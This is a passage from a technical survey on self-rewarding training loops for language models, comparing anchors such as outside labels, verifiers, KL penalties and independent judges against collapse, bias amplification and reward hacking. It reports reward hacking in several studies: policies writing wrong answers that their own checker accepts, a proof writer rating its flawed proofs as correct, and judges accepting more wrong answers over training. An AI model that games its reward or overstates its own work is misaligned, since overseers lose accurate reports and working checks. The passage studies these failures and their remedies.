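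A remedy for one kind of collapse may not work for the other. Keeping the original text in an imitation chain preserves rare cases. But in a self-rewarding loop, adding more unlabelled problems can make collapse more likely, and replaying human-labelled pairs didn't prevent the decline in DICE's third round.

### From short answers to open-ended text

Almost all of this evidence comes from tasks where two answers either match or don't. Two essays on the same prompt almost never match word for word, so a majority vote over essays requires some way of grouping similar ones. He and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover the implicit reward either. Its extension to confidence rewards assumes that a more probable answer always earns a higher reward. The implicit reward can rank a rare answer above a common one if the last round of training raised the rare answer's probability more, so the answer that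 was most probable at the start need not come to dominate.

Iterative DPO also rewards the extreme form of collapse, where every sample is identical, less than majority voting does. Identical samples have identical implicit rewards, so there is no better or worse answer to train on. The loop would stop reinforcing the repeated reply, but nothing would reverse the collapse that had already happened.

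The log-ratio should also reward repetition less. A repeated phrase scores well under average log-probability because it is easy to predict, but if both the policy and the reference model assign it high probability, the log-ratio is close to zero.

The majority-vote runs also changed their labels at every update, while DICE keeps its labels for 300 steps. Three rounds of DICE take 900 steps, close to the 1,000 at which the most stable majority-vote run collapsed, but the policy relabelled its data only three times. The similar rise and fall isn't evidence of a shared cause, particularly since policies trained against fixed judges follow the same curve.

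Ding's mechanism seems more likely to carry over, because it needs only a reward that depends on the policy and a parameter that affects many prompts in the same way. Length fits that description. In DICE without a length penalty, the winners were much longer than the losers, so pairs across many kinds of prompts pushed the policy towards longer answers, while only a few pairs carried the signal for what made an answer good for a particular prompt. The length penalty removes most of the shared push towards longer answers. Other shared habits could then replace it, much as the small network learned another rule after Ding balanced its answers.

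*G-Zero* (2026) uses DPO to train a model on pairs of its own open-ended answers, one written with a hint and one without. It discards pairs whose log-probabilities differ too much, because training on them would pull the policy far from its reference. This limits the change from any one pair, but thousands of small changes in the same direction would still add up.

A direct test would repeat He and colleagues' dataset-size experiment with the implicit reward. It would vary the number of prompts from 32 to 16,384, keep the number of updates and relabelling rounds fixed, and check whether answers to unrelated prompts grow more alike. None of the implicit-reward experiments described earlier varied the number of prompts this way.

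## Which external anchor prevents which failure?

Safeguards against these failures differ in how much information they add to the training loop. A KL penalty only limits drift, a length penalty counters one known bias, and a program that checks answers supplies new information about every answer the policy writes.

| What the safeguard adds | Examples | Effect on a pair that the policy ranks wrongly |
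|---|---|---|
| A limit on drift | KL penalty, frozen reference model, restarting from the initial model, trusting labels less when successive rounds disagree | The worse answer still gains, but more slowly |
| A known constraint | Length penalty, token limit, ban on flattery | The ranking improves only if the constraint targets the cause of the mistake |
| Outside information | Replayed or new human labels, an independent judge, a program, a proof checker | The label can reverse the ranking, if the label is right |

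CREAM's consistency rate is a borderline case, because it compares two versions of the same policy and so uses nothing from outside the loop.

### Why limiting drift can't correct a wrong ranking

If the implicit reward scores a wrong answer 0.2 above a right one, an ideal update with a KL penalty multiplies the odds of the wrong answer over the right one by $e^{0.2/\beta}$. That factor is 7.4 when $\beta$ is 0.1 and 1.22 when $\beta$ is 1. A larger $\beta$ brings it closer to 1 but never below it. The penalty also shrinks the gain on pairs that the reward ranks correctly. Restarting and label smoothing have the same limitation. A smoothed label, for example, still favours the wrong answer as long as it gives that answer a probability above 50%.

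Limiting drift can still help because quality often rises before it falls, and a slower loop gives a developer more time to stop near the peak. Co-rewarding's slowly changing labels also prevented collapse, but a slowly changing teacher can't correct a wrong majority answer that it shares with the policy.

*RLVP* (2026) directly tests whether freezing a self-judge helps. It trains agents with penalties for breaking rules along the way, and the judge is the same model as the policy. On tasks where every attempt failed, penalties from a fixed rule worked in every run. The self-judge caught every violation that the rule caught, but its penalties had no effect on training. A frozen copy of the judge failed in the same way, so the paper attributes the failure to the judge's false alarms, at a rate of about 6%, rather than to changes in the judge.

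When violations are rare, a judge with a 6% false-alarm rate can give most of its penalties to attempts that broke no rule. If 5% of attempts break a rule and the judge catches them all, about 53% of its penalties still fall on attempts that didn't. If only 1% break the rule, that share rises to about 86%.

The self-judge also missed almost all violations of some kinds, even with the rules in its prompt. It detected surface-level problems, but rarely detected when an agent had overwritten a file without reading it first. Larger judges did no better. A short program that searches the agent's log could check this rule reliably.

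### PRIME: correcting the implicit reward with known answers

PRIME, the method mentioned earlier that keeps a separate implicit reward model, shows how outside labels can help this kind of reward. In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) started with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model that they had fine-tuned on worked solutions. They used one copy as the policy and another as the reward model, whose implicit reward for an answer is $r_\phi(y)$.

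For each batch, the policy writes four answers to each of 256 problems. An answer key marks the mathematics and a set of tests marks the code. The reward model then trains on those marks with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,o\log\sigma(r_\phi(y))-(1-o)\log\big(1-\sigma(r_\phi(y))\big)$$

where $o$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the reward model gives a wrong answer a score of 2, it is predicting an 88% chance that the answer is correct. The mark of 0 contradicts that prediction and pushes the score down. A soft label from the reward model itself would have said 88% again and changed nothing.

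The policy trains on both the marks and the implicit reward. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so it can reward or penalize individual tokens, while a mark covers the whole answer. Over 240 updates, the average score on seven mathematics and coding tests rose from 28.8 to 41.0 with PRIME and to 36.9 with the marks alone. PRIME reached 43.9 after 592 updates.

Cui and colleagues also compared frozen and updated reward models. They trained a reward model on 500,000 extra solutions from other models, then froze it. It was good at telling correct answers from wrong ones at first but became steadily less accurate as the policy changed. Updated reward models became more accurate during training, and the policy learned more from an updated version of the same model than from the frozen one.

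The best reward model had no earlier reward training. It started as a copy of the fine-tuned model, so it initially gave every answer a reward of zero, and it learned only from labels on the policy's latest answers. Cui and colleagues suspect that the 500,000 extra solutions hurt because they differed from what the policy wrote. If so, the usefulness of outside labels depends heavily on whether they cover the policy's current answers.

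The runs had no KL penalty, although the algorithm limited the size of each update. Correct labels can apparently make a separate penalty on drift unnecessary, at least for several hundred updates. However, the comparison of frozen and updated rewards comes from a single study. The policy in that study also received the marks directly, so the results can't show how an updated implicit reward would perform as the only source of reward.

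### Kimi K2: training a judge of writing on mathematics

Most requests to a chatbot have no reference answer to check a response against. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), Moonshot AI's model compares its own answers to such requests in pairs, and reinforcement learning uses the resulting rankings as rewards. The model first learned to judge from existing preference data. During reinforcement learning, it keeps training as a judge on its own answers to tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and code.

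The hope is that better judgment on checkable tasks will carry over to subjective ones. The loop has several other anchors. Staff wrote some of the judging criteria for particular kinds of request, and fixed rules forbid answers from opening with praise or explaining why they are good. Answers over a token limit incur a penalty, and hand-picked examples stay in the training mix.

In July 2025, Kimi K2 ranked fifth overall and first among models with downloadable weights on LMSYS Arena, where users who had no part in its training vote between anonymous answers. That ranking reflects the entire training process. The report doesn't include a training run without the checkable tasks for comparison, so it is unclear whether those tasks made the model a better judge of writing.

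The report admits that its criteria may reward overconfidence, because they penalise phrases such as "I might be wrong" and favour a single clear recommendation. This bias comes from the constraint itself, and training the judge on mathematics probably wouldn't correct it, because an answer key doesn't measure whether an answer about an uncertain matter sounds too sure.

### DeepSeekMath-V2: training the judge on expert marks

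Proofs are harder to mark than final answers, because a proof can reach a true conclusion through faulty steps. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) therefore trained a language model to verify proofs. Mathematicians first marked a sample of machine-written proofs as sound (1), sound with minor gaps (0.5) or fatally flawed (0). The verifier writes an analysis and a score, and its reward is higher when its score is closer to the mathematicians'.

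A verifier could still earn that reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while describing a flaw that didn't exist. Experts therefore marked a set of the verifier's analyses too, and the researchers used these marks to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported flaws are real. Including its judgment in the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the proof scores less accurate. These quality figures came from the meta-verifier itself, so the improvement may be somewhat overstated.

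The model that writes the proofs was a poor judge of them. When it wrote and assessed a proof in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found errors. Shao and colleagues made honest self-assessment part of its reward:

$$R=0.76\,s+0.24\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,m$$

Here $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the writer's score for its own proof, and $m$ is the quality of the writer's analysis. With a good analysis ($m=1$), a writer that rates a worthless proof as worthless earns 0.24, while one that rates it as perfect earns 0. A writer that rates a sound proof as sound earns 1.

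The experts supplied labels only for part of the training. In the last two rounds, an automated procedure replaced them:

1. The verifier writes many separate analyses of each new proof.
2. The meta-verification step checks each analysis that reports a flaw, several times, and a majority decides whether the flaw is real.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score survive, the proof gets that score.
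4. If no reported flaw survives, the proof counts as correct. The researchers discard unclear cases or send them to experts.

The verifier then trains on these labels. The system is now close to self-labelling, because the verifier and the proof writer repeatedly start from each other's parameters. The earlier expert marks still shape the labels but add no information about the latest proofs. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments, but they give no agreement rate.

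Repeated checking works well if the verifier's misses are random. If each of 64 analyses has a 10% chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that they all miss it is about 0.1%. But if the verifier can't recognise that type of flaw at all, 64 analyses are no better than one.

The finished system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Experts marked the proofs, so the scores don't depend on the system's own verifier. But they don't show how many more rounds the verifier could have trained on its own labels before it needed new expert marks.

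### Does self-verification count as an outside check?

He et al. argue that the best rewards come from procedures outside the model, because a compiler's verdicts don't become less reliable as the policy improves. To test the idea, though, they used the policy as its own checker. The task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. The model writes an expression, then answers a second prompt asking whether the expression is correct, and that answer is the reward.

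He et al. trained two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 4,000 puzzles and tested them on another 1,000. Both models ended up more accurate with self-verification than with a reward for high average log-probability. Around update 200, the share of correct rewards dropped as the policy began producing wrong answers that the checker accepted. The share then recovered and settled above 50%, and true performance rose throughout.

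The model's earlier training made a large difference. An instruction-tuned version of the smaller model started above 60% accuracy, higher than the base version's final accuracy, and rose to over 80%. It learned with either of two checking prompts, but the base version learned with only one.

He and colleagues class self-verification as an external reward, but the verdict comes from the policy, so this loop has a prompted self-judge and not an anchor. The result shows that training with such a judge can recover from early reward hacking when checking requires only simple arithmetic. It was shown only on Countdown puzzles, and other puzzles can be harder to check. Song and colleagues found that only the largest models they tested could check a completed sudoku grid. When a short program can do the checking, as it can in Countdown, there is little reason to let the policy do it.

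### How large a share of labels must come from outside?

A simple calculation suggests that the answer depends on whether the policy's own labels are soft or hard. Suppose the policy gives the worse answer in a pair a 90% chance of being better, while people would give it 20%. People supply a share $\rho$ of the labels for this pair, and the policy supplies the rest. With ideal training against a fixed reference model, the policy's next prediction is the average label:

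$$p_{t+1}=\rho\,h+(1-\rho)\,s_t$$

Here $h$ is the human probability and $s_t$ is the policy's label. A soft label equals the policy's current prediction, so its distance from $h$ is multiplied by $1-\rho$ each round. Even with 10% human labels, the ranking becomes correct after nine rounds.

A hard label is 1 as long as the policy ranks the worse answer higher. If half the labels are human, the policy's prediction settles at 60% and the ranking never changes. People would have to supply more than 62.5% of the labels for this pair to reverse the ranking. Most self-labelling loops use hard labels, so a modest amount of replay may fail to correct mistakes the policy makes with high confidence.

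Real replay is less direct, because the old human pairs' answers differ from the ones the policy now writes. Chen and colleagues tried five replay shares on Zephyr, and 50% worked best. With only old pairs, the second round left the policy worse than it was at the start. More outside data can therefore be harmful if it is out of date, although these results come from one method.

### What the theory of accumulating data adds

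Researchers studying models that imitate earlier models' text face a similar question about how much original data those models need. The simplest example is a model that estimates an average from $n$ observations with variance $\sigma^2$. Each new generation draws $n$ artificial observations centred on the latest estimate. If it keeps only those, the variance of the estimate grows by $\sigma^2/n$ every generation, without limit.

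If each generation keeps all earlier data as well, the newest batch makes up only $1/k$ of the data at generation $k$ and adds only $1/k^2$ as much variance. The total approaches

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1+\frac14+\frac19+\cdots\right)=\frac{\pi^2}{6}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

which is about 1.64 times the variance of the first estimate. This is the constant in the title of *Universality of the $\pi^2/6$ Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024). It fits the argument in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that accumulating data prevents collapse and does not merely delay it. The original data's share of the total falls towards zero along the way, so, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out, keeping that share above some minimum is sufficient to prevent collapse but not necessary.

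*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It finds that mixing in real data does not prevent collapse unless the share of synthetic data shrinks to zero. The disagreement is partly about definitions. That paper compares a mixture with the same amount of purely real data, so it counts a lasting but limited loss as collapse, while the work on accumulation tests whether errors keep growing. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) finds that accumulation works only for sufficiently well-behaved models, and proves that others can collapse severely even when all the original data stays in the training set.

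The simple averaging model leaves out the labeller, which in a self-labelling loop favours some outputs over others. Suppose this selection shifts every new batch by $b$, for example towards longer answers.

| Training data in each generation | Total shift after 100 generations |
|---|---|
| Only the newest batch | $99b$ |
| All batches so far | About $4.2b$, and still growing |
| 10% original data, the rest from the newest batch | Just under $9b$, its limit |
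| 50% original data, the rest from the newest batch | $b$, its limit |

Accumulating data prevents random errors from growing without limit, but it only slows the growth of a consistent bias. Keeping a fixed share $\rho$ of original data caps the resulting shift at $b(1-\rho)/\rho$. This cap depends on training every generation from scratch. Iterative DPO continues from the latest policy, so replaying original data may not cap the shift there.

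### How accurate must an outside check be?

Suppose a checker accepts a share $a$ of correct answers and a share $b$ of wrong ones, and the policy trains only on accepted answers. In the ideal case where the policy learns to imitate those answers exactly, each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $a/b$, so accuracy rises as long as the checker is better than chance ($a > b$). For example, a checker that accepts 60% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones would raise accuracy from 50% to 86% in ten rounds.

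That conclusion depends on the checker treating all wrong answers alike. Suppose 50% of answers are correct, 40% are wrong in ways the checker can sometimes detect, and 10% are wrong but pass as often as correct ones. Filtering removes the detectable errors, but accuracy can't rise above 83%. If the other errors pass even slightly more often than correct answers, they eventually make up most of the answers that remain. Real training also tolerates less noise than the formula suggests. In Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment, randomly misreading 15% of the features left the policy worse than it was at the start.

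It is unclear how often a loop needs outside labels, because none of these systems was tested at different labeling frequencies with everything else kept the same. PRIME gets new outside labels with every batch, but DeepSeekMath-V2 went two rounds without expert labels for its verifier. A loop like DICE repeats its accidental errors every round, so faster loops probably need more frequent correction.

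### The weakest anchors that have worked

Some fairly weak measures have reduced each failure, although the evidence for most of them comes from one study.

| Failure | Weakest anchor shown to help | Evidence | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias amplification | Restarting each cycle from the initial model or, for length, a length penalty | Most traits stopped growing in Roe and colleagues' restarted runs. The penalty improved DICE's length-controlled results. One study for each | Biases in the initial model, and biases that nobody has measured |
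| Reward hacking | A small labelled set for deciding when to stop, or outcome labels if training is to continue | About 174 labelled problems located the peak in one majority-vote study. Updated rewards stayed accurate in PRIME, while the frozen one declined | Stopping gives up further gains, and outcome labels require checkable tasks |
| Collapse | Labels that change slowly or not at all | A slow teacher prevented collapse in Co-rewarding's runs of about 330 updates. Stored votes also worked in one study, but training repeatedly on stored answers failed in another | Wrong majority answers remain wrong, and much longer runs are untested |

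### When no checker exists

For essays, advice and conversation, the usual substitute for a checker is another language model. It adds more when its mistakes differ from the policy's. In their survey of training beyond human supervision, Yang and colleagues warn that correlated errors become a greater risk as feedback relies less on independent evidence.

Suppose the policy and an outside judge each mislabel 20% of pairs, and a developer keeps only the pairs on which they agree. If their errors are independent, about 6% of the remaining labels are wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, about 14% are wrong, and if they always make the same mistakes, 20% are still wrong. The developer sees the most agreement in the last case, where the outside judge adds no information.

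A judge from the same family as the model it grades is more likely to share that model's mistakes, because the two often have similar training data and because judges prefer their own family's writing, as *Who Judges Matters* found. A judge from a different family helps only if it makes different mistakes. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, a separate Qwen judge accepted more and more of a Gemma model's wrong answers as training went on.

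Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel of models against medical and science experts, one criterion at a time, but they can't rule out errors the panel shares with the judges it was meant to assess. To address gaps in their criteria, they propose penalizing specific faults, changing the weights or updating the criteria during training, but they haven't tested these changes.

A developer can measure how often the policy and the judge make the same errors with a modest number of human labels. Suppose each gets 100 of 500 labelled pairs wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 20 pairs. An overlap of 60 would mean their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The pairs need to include the policy's latest answers, because training can teach it new mistakes that the judge also misses.

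Other outside evidence is available for some open-ended work. The business results in *AgenticGen* came from real advertisements, and physicians wrote the criteria that Ye and colleagues used for medical answers. User feedback is easier to collect but less independent than it looks. Roe and colleagues cite evidence that people's preferences can drift towards a model's existing habits as they use it. Labels from regular users could then confirm the habits that a developer wants them to correct, so some labels should come from people who rarely use the model.
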